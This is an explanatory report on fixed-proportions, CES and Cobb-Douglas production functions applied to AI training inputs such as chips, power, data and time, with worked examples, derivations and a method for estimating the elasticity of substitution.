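# Fixed-proportions and constant-elasticity-of-substitution production functions for AI training inputs

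## Production functions and the inputs to a training run

A production function gives the maximum output that each combination of inputs can produce. Economists first wrote them for factories and national economies, with labour and machinery as the inputs. More recently, researchers have applied them to training large AI models, where the inputs include chips, electric power, data, time and people who know how to design a training run. The choice of function matters when these inputs grow at different speeds. In a fixed-proportions function, also called a Leontief function, inputs combine in fixed ratios, and the input that is scarcest relative to those ratios limits output. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets more of one input partly make up for less of another, to a degree set by a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

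According to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, with 27 megawatts of installed power. If a developer had four times the chips (64,000) but only twice the power (54 megawatts) and trained for the same 72 days, would the run be two times larger, four times larger or something in between?

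Each chip draws 1,700 watts by Epoch AI's figure, which includes cooling and supporting hardware, so 54 MW can power about 32,000 chips. If the developer leaves the other 32,000 off, the run doubles in size. The developer could instead run all 64,000 chips at a lower speed. If slowing a chip reduces its power use proportionally more than its speed, this allows more computation than leaving half the chips off, and the run more than doubles in size.

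### What each input does

Chips do the arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model's training compute is the number of FLOP in its final training run, which equals the number of chips times the seconds they run times their average speed. That average is well below the advertised peak. Llama 3.1 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips over 72 days, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. This is 40% of an H100's peak at the 16-bit precision Meta used. *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates the compute of a much smaller model in the same way, as measured speed times chip-hours, and reports an average of about 21% of peak. The largest run of known size, by Epoch AI's count, is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

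In a joint forecast, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI found that the compute of the largest training runs grew 4 to 5 times a year, while their power draw grew 2.2 times a year, to more than 100 MW. Longer runs explain part of the gap, because they spread the same work over more days. The rest comes from better hardware, as the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. Economists call this hardware improvement technical progress rather than substitution, because a chip that needs less power per operation changes the production function itself, whereas substitution means choosing a different mix of inputs under the same function.

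In raw FLOP, 32,000 chips over 36 days do the same work as 16,000 over 72, so a developer short of chips can train for longer. But better algorithms and cheaper chips arrive in the meantime, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It also estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year since 2020, and that this trend will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Using more chips to shorten a run also has a limit, because a model learns from batches of data one after another, and beyond a certain batch size extra chips speed up the learning very little.

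Data is the text, code and images that the model learns from, counted in tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in other media). Tokens and model size together determine compute, through an approximation that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and many other papers use: training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, allows a check. Its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. (The team put a clean repeat of the run at about 90 days on 4,096 chips, with some 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.)

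A training run can use more data without using more compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens but uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. With only those active parameters counted, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the Apertus figure for more than 1.5 times as much data. This estimate is rough because the formula suits models that use every parameter on every token.

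Chips also produced data for Beam's training. After the first stage, Reflection AI ran four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, on 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The model generated over 100 million attempts, which served as training data. For ordinary text, Epoch AI's very speculative estimate is that a developer who replaced human writing with machine-generated text of equal quality would need roughly twice as much compute.

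Researchers add no FLOP to a training run, but they influence how effectively the run uses its FLOP by designing the model, choosing the data and selecting the settings. They learn how to make these choices through experiments, which use research compute, as distinct from the training compute of the final run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat researchers and research compute as the two inputs to a production function whose output is better algorithms.

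### Isoquants, marginal products and the elasticity of substitution

The remaining definitions are easier with numbers. Let C and P stand for chips and power as multiples of the Llama 3.1 run, so that C = 1 and P = 1 give a run of size 1, and hold time fixed. Take this production function, chosen for its easy arithmetic:

$$Y = \frac{2CP}{C+P}$$

With four times the chips and twice the power it gives 16/6, or 2.67.

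An isoquant is the curve of all input combinations that give the same output. Under this rule, a run of size 2 can use (C = 2, P = 2), (3, 1.5) or (6, 1.2). Each additional unit of chips saves less power than the one before. Going from 2 to 3 units of chips saves 0.5 units of power, and going from 3 to 6 saves only 0.3 more.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit from a small increase in that input, with the other inputs held constant. At (2, 2), it is 0.5 for both chips and power. At (3, 1.5), where power is scarcer, it is 0.22 for chips and 0.89 for power.

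The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative marginal product changes by one percent, with output held constant. For example, output stays at 2 when a firm moves from 2 units each of chips and power to 3 units of chips and 1.5 of power. Chips per unit of power double from 1 to 2, while the marginal product of power relative to chips doubles twice, from 1 to 4, so σ = 0.5. A firm that minimises its costs buys each input up to the point where the last dollar spent on either adds the same output, so σ can be inferred from its purchases. If power becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips, the firm in this example will use about 0.5% more chips per unit of power. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes.

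AI papers use both the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the plain elasticity, which is a different quantity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI systems that speed up AI research, defines a plain elasticity as the percentage change in an output from a one percent change in one input, with other inputs fixed. At (3, 1.5) the elasticity is 0.33 for chips and 0.67 for power. These values change along the curve, while σ under this rule is 0.5 everywhere.

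### The three functions

The fixed-proportions function for two inputs is

$$Y = \min\left(\frac{X_1}{a_1}, \frac{X_2}{a_2}\right)$$

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the inputs and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts that one unit of output requires. With the Llama run as the unit, a₁ is 16,000 chips and a₂ is 27 MW. The developer with 64,000 chips and 54 MW gets min(4, 2) = 2. Its isoquants are right angles, since more chips alone add nothing and σ = 0.

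The CES function keeps the same scaled inputs and averages them:

$$Y = \left[\pi\left(\frac{X_1}{a_1}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\pi)\left(\frac{X_2}{a_2}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The share parameter π is the weight on the first input. If firms minimise cost, π equals that input's share of spending at the reference point, here the Llama run. The function is named for its σ, which is the same at every input mix. The rule 2CP/(C + P) from above is the case π = 0.5, ρ = −1, which can be read as describing two necessary steps whose resource requirements add up. Cunningham and colleagues use the same form, up to a constant, for a training method with two component algorithms that each require compute, where improving one stops helping once the other accounts for nearly all the compute.

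The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs, each raised to a power:

$$Y = \left(\frac{X_1}{a_1}\right)^{\pi}\left(\frac{X_2}{a_2}\right)^{1-\pi}$$

Both of the other functions are limits of the CES. Write x₁ and x₂ for the scaled inputs. For σ → 0, ρ goes to minus infinity. Suppose x₁ is the smaller and take it outside the bracket:

$$Y = x_1\left[\pi + (1-\pi)\left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

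Because x₂/x₁ exceeds 1, (x₂/x₁)^ρ goes to zero as ρ goes to negative infinity. The bracket then approaches π, and π^(1/ρ) approaches 1. Output therefore approaches x₁, the smaller input, which is the fixed-proportions rule.

For σ → 1, ρ goes to zero and the formula turns into one divided by zero in the exponent, so the logarithm is the way in:

$$\ln Y = \frac{\ln\left[\pi x_1^{\rho} + (1-\pi)x_2^{\rho}\right]}{\rho}$$

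The numerator and denominator both go to zero as ρ approaches zero, so we can apply L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces each with its derivative with respect to ρ. The limit is π ln x₁ + (1 − π) ln x₂, the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas function.

Papers use both σ and ρ, and they define ρ in different ways. This report uses σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5, ρ = 0 means σ = 1, and ρ = 0.5 means σ = 2. *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025) uses the same formula, as does *Finite-Horizon Reversible Investment under Multi-Factor Dynamics* (2026), with θ in place of ρ. Whitfill and Wu write everything in σ. Older work often reverses the sign of ρ, as in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), which uses σ = 1/(1 + ρ). A reported ρ of 1 therefore means perfect substitutes under the first formula and σ = 0.5 under the second, so comparing estimates requires checking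 which formula each paper uses.

The developer's answer now depends on σ and on the shares. The last column below replaces equal shares with a rough guess at real ones. Epoch AI expects the infrastructure to power a run to cost about 40% as much as its chips by 2030, which would make chips 71% of their combined cost.

| σ | ρ | Run size, equal shares | Run size, chips' share 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
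| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 2.83 | 3.28 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

No value of σ makes the run four times as large, because the CES function is a kind of average and gives power some weight. Once σ reaches 0.5, the share parameter affects the result more than σ does, but only because the two inputs are so close to balance. With a hundred times the chips and still twice the power, equal shares make the run 2 times as large at σ = 0, 3.9 times at σ = 0.5 and 14.1 times at σ = 1. If power stays at that level, the run can never exceed 4 times its original size at σ = 0.5, however many chips the developer adds, while at σ = 1 it has no limit.

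With more than two inputs, the plain CES formula requires the same σ for every pair. A nested CES allows σ to differ by first combining some inputs into a bundle, such as chips and power, and then combining that bundle with the other inputs under a different σ.

Charles Cobb, a mathematician, and Paul Douglas, an economist, published their production function in 1928 and fitted it to American manufacturing. John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently in 1933. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables of the American economy assume fixed proportions, in which each industry needs a set amount of every other industry's product per unit of its own output. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the CES function into general use with a 1961 paper that also estimated σ for labour and capital.

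### Raw FLOP and the quality of the model

So far the output has been the size of the run in FLOP, but developers want a good model, which has a different production function. Multiplying Apertus's parameters by ten and dividing its tokens by ten would leave the raw FLOP unchanged but almost certainly produce a worse model, since 700 billion parameters would have only 1.5 trillion tokens to learn from. Researchers are also an input to model quality, though they were not an input to FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. They report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Raw training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a common stand-in for model quality.

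σ does not depend on the scale used for quality. It comes from the shape of the isoquants, so a benchmark score and a prediction error give the same σ if they rank every run in the same order. Raw FLOP and quality rank runs differently, and an estimate of σ for one says little about the other. The same caution applies to Whitfill and Wu's production function, whose output is the rate at which algorithms improve. Its σ, between researchers and research compute, could be high while chips and power remain locked together, or the reverse.

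The difference between a limit on raw FLOP and a limit on model quality matters most for data. A shortage of data doesn't cap raw FLOP, because a developer can always enlarge the model or train on the same tokens again. To convert a stock of data into a largest possible run, Epoch AI has to consider quality, using the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which dataset and model size should grow in proportion. Thirty times the data then goes with thirty times the parameters and supports 900 times the compute. A limit on power, by contrast, caps raw FLOP however good the model is, so Epoch AI's 2030 ceilings for power and data measure different things in the same unit.

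## What theory says about rigid and flexible input ratios

Chips, megawatts, tokens and days have no unit in common, so a function that combines all four needs some way to put them on one scale. Economists measure each input against its level in one reference case. The result is the normalised CES function, which works for any number of inputs:

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[\sum_i \pi_i\left(\frac{X_i}{X_{i0}}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

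Y₀ is the output of the reference run, X_i0 is the amount of input i that the run used, and π_i is that input's share of the run's cost. With chips and power as the only inputs and the Llama 3.1 run as the reference, this is the two-input CES function from the previous section. Below, x_i = X_i/X_i0 is the amount of input i as a multiple of its reference level.

### Why the function needs a reference point

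Without the reference, the function uses raw quantities of chips and power: Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)P^ρ]^(1/ρ). The meaning of α then depends on the units, so it can't be read directly as a share. For the Llama cluster with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, if C counts single chips (16,000) and P counts megawatts (27), 1% more power adds 0.998% to output and 1% more chips adds 0.002%. If C counts thousands of chips (16) and α stays at 0.5, 1% more power adds 0.37% and 1% more chips adds 0.63%.

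In an ordinary CES function, only σ is free of units, so data cannot determine α until the units are stated. Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, compare α to Newton's gravitational constant G, whose value depends on the units of mass and distance. They trace the point to De Jong, who showed in 1967 that the CES functions in Robert Solow's 1956 growth paper and in the 1961 paper by Arrow and his co-authors add terms of different dimensions. The Cobb-Douglas function avoids the problem because it multiplies its inputs, so a change of units only rescales the result.

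The reference point also lets economists compare different values of σ. In the example with chips in thousands, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 while keeping α at 0.5 raises the chips' share of cost at the Llama mix from 63% to 83%, so comparing the two results would mix a change in σ with a change in shares. In 1989, Olivier de La Grandville proposed fixing a baseline point and its shares before varying σ, so that all the curves pass through that point with the same slope.

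The cost shares and input quantities must come from the same run. The 71% chip share column in the previous section's table is only an approximation because it paired a 2030 cost ratio with a 2024 run. Away from the reference point, input i's cost share is π_i x_i^ρ divided by the sum of these terms over all inputs. When σ is below 1, an input that grows faster than the others therefore loses share. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a study of automation and economic growth, give American computers as an example. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. They read this as what σ below 1 implies. However, the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when computing power was also growing quickly.

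### When one input is stuck

Suppose input s stays at x_s times its reference level while every other input grows without limit. For σ below 1, ρ is negative, so each of the other terms π_i x_i^ρ shrinks to zero and only the stuck input's term remains:

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} \to \left[\pi_s x_s^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \pi_s^{1/\rho}\, x_s = \pi_s^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\, x_s$$

The last step uses 1/ρ = σ/(σ − 1). Output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the stuck input. The table shows output as the other inputs grow, for a stuck input that accounts for a quarter of the cost (π = 0.25, x_s = 1).

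| σ | Others × 10 | Others × 100 | Others unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 32 | no limit |

At σ = 0.1 the function is close to fixed proportions, and doubling the other inputs brings output to its limit. At σ = 0.7, increasing the other inputs a hundredfold still leaves output below half its limit, so the limit has little practical effect over that range. The exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows very fast as σ approaches 1, reaching 9 at σ = 0.9, where the limit is about 260,000.

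Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI systems that do AI research could speed it up without more hardware, uses the same formula. It treats research compute as fixed and research labour as unlimited, and gives each a share of one half. The fastest possible pace of software progress is then about 6 times today's at σ = 0.71, 32 times at σ = 0.83 and 1,024 times at σ = 0.91. No data set is likely to distinguish a σ of 0.83 from one of 0.91 with confidence.

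The limit also depends on the stuck input's share, and a smaller share gives a higher limit. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1/π, so it is 2 for an input that makes up half the cost and 20 for one that makes up 5%. When an input's share is small at the reference point, small changes in its quantity barely affect output, and the CES function extrapolates that weak response to extreme shortages. The extrapolation can be badly wrong for an input that is cheap but indispensable, such as the cooling in a data centre. Under fixed proportions the share has no effect, because its exponent is zero.

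If several inputs are limited, each has its own limit π_i^(−σ/(1−σ)) x_i, and output stays below the smallest of them. Jones and Tonetti call this property "weak links". In their model, output comes from many tasks that combine with σ below 1, and it stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks. Their limit is the weakest task itself, without a share factor, because they measure each task in units that already include its share. The two limits are otherwise the same.

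### Nested functions

The normalised CES still has one σ for every pair, which a nested CES relaxes. For a training run, its first stage could combine chips c and power p into raw FLOP, F, and its second could combine F with data d into effective compute, Q:

$$F = \left[\pi_C c^{\rho_1} + \pi_P p^{\rho_1}\right]^{1/\rho_1}, \qquad Q = \left[\pi_F F^{\rho_2} + \pi_D d^{\rho_2}\right]^{1/\rho_2}$$

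Each quantity is a multiple of its value in the reference run. The arrangement fits the distinction between raw FLOP and model quality because data enters only the second stage.

A shortage then passes through both stages, and a tight limit on power can still leave a loose limit on quality. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.2 between chips and power, with power making up 29% of their combined cost, and 0.8 between FLOP and data, with FLOP having 80% of the weight. If power is fixed at its reference level and chips are unlimited, raw FLOP can reach 0.29^(−0.25), or about 1.4 times the reference. If data is also unlimited, effective compute can reach 0.29^(−0.25) × 0.8^(−4), or about 3.3 times the reference. If the second σ were 1 or more, effective compute would have no upper limit, even though raw FLOP would still stop at about 1.4 times the reference.

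Nesting requires someone to choose which inputs go together, and the choice affects the results. It also does not give every pair of inputs its own constant σ. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1962 that, on the usual measure for more than two inputs, different pairs can have different constant elasticities only if the inputs fall into groups with a σ of exactly 1 between groups. With any other σ in the second stage, the elasticity between chips and data stays constant, but the elasticity between chips and power changes with the input mix because it depends on FLOP's share of total cost.

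### The inputs to a training run, pair by pair

Training compute obeys an accounting identity, in which utilisation is a chip's average speed as a fraction of its peak speed:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

**Chips and time.** The identity multiplies chips by time, so half the chips for twice the time gives the same FLOP, and doubling both gives four times the FLOP. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1 and an exponent of 1 on each input. The exponents add up to 2 because chips are a stock and the run uses up chip-days. A developer who rents chips by the day pays the same whether they use all the chips or half as many for twice as long.

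An identity always holds, so it cannot show whether one factor can change while the others stay fixed. For example, utilisation may fall as a developer adds chips, because more of them wait for data from each other. Extending a training run is useful only up to about nine months. Runs also have a minimum time, because developers must process batches in sequence. Epoch AI calls this minimum the latency wall and finds that it would stop runs only at sizes well above those that power and chips are likely to allow. Chips and time substitute freely between these two limits, and hardly at all beyond them.

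**Chips and power.** A given chip at a given clock speed draws a fixed amount of power, so at that setting the proportions are rigid. The developer can change the setting. A textbook approximation is that the power a chip uses to switch its circuits rises with the cube of its clock speed, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. Suppose a fraction φ of the power draw at full speed does not depend on speed at all, and the rest follows the cube rule. If r is the power available per chip, as a fraction of the full-speed draw, then each chip can run at speed

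$$s = \left(\frac{r-\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right)^{1/3}$$

The developer with four times Llama's chips and twice its power has r = 0.5. With no fixed draw, each chip runs at 79% of full speed and the run is 3.2 times Llama's size. With φ = 0.3, each runs at 66% and the run is 2.6 times the size. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 chip draws 700 of the 1,700 watts, and the other 1,000 go to cooling, networking and supporting hardware. If those 1,000 watts did not fall when the chip slowed down, φ would be 0.59. The developer would then do best to leave some chips off and run the others at 89% speed, for a run 2.03 times the size, almost exactly the fixed-proportions answer of 2. In practice cooling needs fall with heat, so the run should be more than 2.03 times the size, and experiments with slowed chips can measure how much more.

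The elasticity follows from the speed formula by differentiation:

$$\sigma = 1 - \frac{3\varphi}{2r}$$

With φ = 0, the elasticity of substitution between chips and power is 1 everywhere, and the function is Cobb-Douglas with a share of two thirds for chips and one third for power. With φ = 0.3, the elasticity is 0.55 at full power, 0.1 at half power and zero at 45% of full power. At 45%, each chip runs at its most efficient speed, and extra chips are useful only as spares. Extra chips can save power, but once every chip runs at top speed, extra power cannot replace chips.

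A developer can also choose between older, cheaper chips that need more power for each operation and newer ones that need less. At any one date, this is substitution between spending on chips and power, while the arrival of better chips over the years is technical progress. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit precision on an H100 doubles the number of operations per second, which doubles both FLOP per chip and FLOP per watt and leaves the ratio of chips to power unchanged.

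Epoch AI expects training runs in 2030 to need 24 times less power per FLOP than Llama 3.1, the product of 4 for better hardware, 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and 3 for longer runs. Only the last factor substitutes one input for another with technology held fixed. A longer run spreads the same energy over more time, so it needs less power, just as it needs fewer chips. The forecast already includes all three savings before anyone chooses a σ, so counting them again as substitution would overstate the size of the run.

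**Data and compute.** With FLOP fixed, a developer who doubles the tokens must halve the parameters, and experiments must determine how much this lowers quality. A developer short of data can also use chips to generate it. If chips can produce useful data at a steady cost, a shortage of data raises spending on compute but no longer sets a maximum on output. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has been "data-augmenting", meaning that a model learns as much from one token as it previously did from several. If that is right, the effective supply of data grows even when the number of tokens does not.

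Researchers can design experiments that need less compute, and extra compute can replace some of their judgement by letting them test more options. Theory gives no strong reason to expect any particular elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu find that the two are substitutes under one specification and complements under the other.

### Why ratios loosen with time and scale

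Firms can make most of the choices above only before they build a data centre. Economists describe this with a putty-clay model. Leif Johansen set out the idea in 1959, and Edmund Phelps named it a few years later. A firm can shape the input ratio like putty before it builds a machine, but once the machine exists the ratio is fixed, like fired clay. The same industry can therefore have a σ near zero for existing plants and a σ near 1 for planned ones.

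A finished data centre has a grid connection, transformers and cooling of a fixed size. If power runs short, its owner can slow the chips or switch some off, but can do little else. A developer who is still planning can choose another site, buy more efficient chips or pay for a new power plant. According to Epoch AI, a rapid expansion of gas or solar power takes three to five years from the decision. A shortage that developers foresee in 2026 can therefore be quite mild by 2030, while the same shortage discovered in 2029 would be close to a hard limit.

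A fleet's input ratio adjusts faster when more of its capacity is new. Suppose σ is 1 for new plants and 0 for old ones. In an industry where new plants make up 10% of capacity each year, a 1% rise in the price of power changes the fleet's input ratio by roughly 0.1% in the first year. An economist who looked only at that year would estimate σ at about 0.1. If a developer's capacity grows fourfold in a year, three quarters of it is new, and the first-year response is about 0.75%. Training compute has grown at about that rate, although the share of new capacity is lower when measured in chips, because each new chip provides more compute. AI developers should therefore adjust their ratios faster than ordinary manufacturers, provided that their sites are new as well as their chips.

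Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI research. If the number of AI researchers suddenly rose while compute stayed fixed, they would gain little at first, but they could then redesign the research process to use more labor relative to compute. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks. That could be true of how a laboratory chooses its experiments, but the ratio of chips to power can't change that quickly because it depends on building factories, cables and power stations.

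Scale also makes input ratios more flexible, because some ways of substituting one input for another have a large fixed cost. A company that will buy a million chips can justify designing one that uses less power, or training one model across several sites to draw on more than one electricity grid. But scale can make ratios more rigid too, because larger models have more sequential work in each training step, which limits how much extra chips can shorten the run.

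### Rigid techniques that add up to a flexible function

Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that a flexible production function can also come from techniques that are each completely rigid. He imagined an industry of many small producers, each with limited capacity and its own fixed requirements, a₁ and a₂, of two inputs per unit of output. A producer operates only if its cost per unit, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, is no more than the price of the product, where w₁ and w₂ are the input prices. If the first input becomes more expensive, producers that need a lot of it shut down, and the industry as a whole uses less of it per unit of output, even though no individual producer has changed its method.

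The form of the industry's function depends on how capacity is spread over the different requirements. Houthakker assumed a Pareto distribution, in which capacity is proportional to a₁^(α₁−1) a₂^(α₂−1). With the product's price set at 1, adding up all the producers that operate gives an output proportional to w₁^(−α₁) w₂^(−α₂). Spending on each input turns out to be proportional to the same expression, so each input takes a constant fraction of the value of output, whatever the prices. Constant fractions are the mark of a Cobb-Douglas function, and solving for output gives

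$$Y \propto X_1^{\alpha_1/(1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)}\, X_2^{\alpha_2/(1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)}$$

The industry has σ = 1 although every producer in it has σ = 0.

Charles Jones reached a related result in 2005 for a single producer who can pick from a list of techniques. In terms of a training run, let a technique yield u FLOP per chip and v FLOP per watt over a fixed time, so that it gives min(uC, vP). Suppose the developer knows N techniques, drawn at random, and the chance that u exceeds a level z falls as z^(−β), while the chance for v falls as z^(−α), independently of u. These are again Pareto distributions. A technique gives more than y FLOP only if u > y/C and v > y/P, and the probability of both is proportional to

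$$\left(\frac{y}{C}\right)^{-\beta}\left(\frac{y}{P}\right)^{-\alpha} = C^{\beta}P^{\alpha}\,y^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With a large number of techniques, the best one therefore gives an output that scales as

$$Y \propto \left(N\,C^{\beta}P^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

up to a random factor for the luck of the draw. This is Cobb-Douglas with share β/(α + β) for chips. When the developer has plenty of chips and little power, it switches to a technique that is good with power. Since techniques take time to find and adopt, Jones treats the rigid function as the short run and the Cobb-Douglas function as the long run.

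Houthakker's version fits frontier training poorly. It requires many producers with widely different methods, but only a few laboratories train the largest models, and many of them use chips from the same supplier. More importantly, the question is how large a single run can be, and other companies' use of different methods does not make a run larger.

Jones's version needs only one producer, so the small number of laboratories is not a problem for it. It does need a long list of techniques with independent draws, and independence is doubtful here because a new chip generation usually raises FLOP per chip and FLOP per watt together, as does the move to 8-bit arithmetic. In the extreme case where v is always proportional to u, one technique is best at every ratio of chips to power, and the long-run function is as rigid as the short-run one. Substitution comes from techniques that give up some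 of one kind of efficiency for the other, such as slowing a chip. In the example with φ = 0.3, running at 66% speed gives 0.66 times the FLOP per chip and 1.32 times the FLOP per watt, but slowing the chip past its most efficient speed gives no further gain in FLOP per watt. Weaker dependence than this between the draws leads to σ values other than 1, so there is no particular reason to expect the exact Cobb-Douglas result in AI training. The argument that σ rises as developers gain time to change technique does not depend on that result.

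### Objections to the CES function

In the clock-speed example, σ fell from 0.55 to zero as power per chip fell by a little more than half, which contradicts the assumption that σ is constant. A CES function fitted near full speed would therefore put the limit on FLOP far too high. With σ = 0.55 and a power share of 48%, the values at full speed when φ = 0.3, the function implies that unlimited chips could multiply output by about 2.5 with power unchanged, compared with 1.33 in the physical model. New techniques can instead make the estimated limit too low, because an extreme shortage makes it worthwhile to develop methods that nobody would bother with today. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues let their elasticities change over time because a feedback loop that is strong now may weaken when one of its inputs runs short.

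Forethought uses the stuck-input limit as evidence about σ. It argues that if compute were fixed, unlimited AI researchers could surely speed up software progress more than tenfold. With equal shares, this rules out ρ below −0.3, or σ below 0.77, and Forethought's preferred range for σ is 0.83 to 1. This inference requires σ to stay constant all the way out to unlimited labour. A reader could accept the tenfold gain and still think σ is low near today's input mix by dropping that assumption. Forethought, which presents the note as rough, makes much the same criticism of its opponents. Estimates of σ often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and Forethought calls extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude "truly heroic".

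A single σ for all four inputs is even harder to defend. Chips and time multiply over most of the useful range, so σ = 1 for that pair. For chips and power, σ may be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, depending on the fixed power draw and the time available for planning. Data doesn't enter raw FLOP at all. A single σ would average these different relationships, and it would be most wrong for whichever input ran short. A nested function handles this better because σ can differ between groups of inputs, but it needs more parameters, and nobody has measured any of them well. Even with guessed values, it is useful for showing which guess the answer depends on.

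A common way to forecast the largest possible training run is to estimate a separate ceiling for each input and take the lowest. Under CES, the forecast is at or above that level, because the function is an average, which is never below its smallest term. The last objection is that the inputs share a budget, which can put the developer below the lowest ceiling under either fixed proportions or CES.

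Suppose chip supply would allow a run of size 10 and power supply one of size 8, so the lowest ceiling is 8. Each unit of size costs 1 for chips and 0.4 for power infrastructure, the ratio Epoch AI expects by 2030. A developer with a budget of 7 could afford chips alone for a run of size 7, or power alone for a run of size 17.5. Buying both, it can afford only a run of size 7/1.4 = 5, which is smaller than any of the limits considered separately. Epoch AI says its ceilings concern what is technically feasible and that it leaves a full analysis of investment aside, so they are upper bounds, not forecasts of what developers will build.

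Scarcity usually raises an input's price before it imposes a hard limit, so the effect of σ also depends on the budget. Under a CES function, the cost of a unit of output relative to the reference is [Σ π_i q_i^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)), where q_i is the price of input i relative to its reference price. If the price of power infrastructure doubles and the budget stays the same, the run shrinks to 78% of its former size at σ = 0, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 82% at σ = 1. If the price rises tenfold, the figures are 28%, 38% and 52%.

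Training competes with serving customers and running experiments for chips and power, as well as for money. Epoch AI assumes that the best-supplied American company could put about 26% of the country's AI data-centre power into one run. Generating data uses chips from the same pool, so a developer that solves a data shortage this way has fewer left for training, unless it makes the data before the run begins.

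## Estimates from economic data

Theory allows σ between chips and power to lie anywhere from near 0 to near 1, so its value has to be measured. Nobody has decades of data on the chips and power used in training runs, but economists have such data on capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour, and have estimated σ for that pair since 1961. Their published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.5. The reasons for this spread matter here as much as the estimates, because the same regression on chips and power will have the same problems.

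### From cost minimisation to a regression

A firm wants to produce a given output as cheaply as possible. It pays a wage w for each unit of labour L and a rental price r for each unit of capital K. The rental price is the yearly cost of using the capital, including interest and depreciation. Let A_K and A_L stand for the efficiency of the two inputs, so that doubling A_L has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. Technical progress is neutral if it raises both efficiencies equally and biased if it raises one more than the other. With K and L measured relative to a reference point, the CES function is

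$$Y = \left[\pi (A_K K)^{\rho} + (1-\pi)(A_L L)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

At the lowest cost, the ratio of the marginal products equals the ratio of the prices:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{A_K}{A_L}\right)^{\rho}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho-1} = \frac{r}{w}$$

Since ρ − 1 = −1/σ and ρσ = σ − 1, raising both sides to the power −σ and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{A_K}{A_L} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

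The first-order-condition regression estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, as the slope of the log input ratio on the log relative price.

Suppose three factories use the same technology in towns with different wages. The wage relative to the rental price of capital is 1 in the first town, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The factories use 100, 150 and 200 units of capital per worker. The least-squares line through the logs has a slope of 0.5, so σ = 0.5. (An exact σ of 0.5 would give the second factory 141 units, so the points lie close to the line but not on it.)

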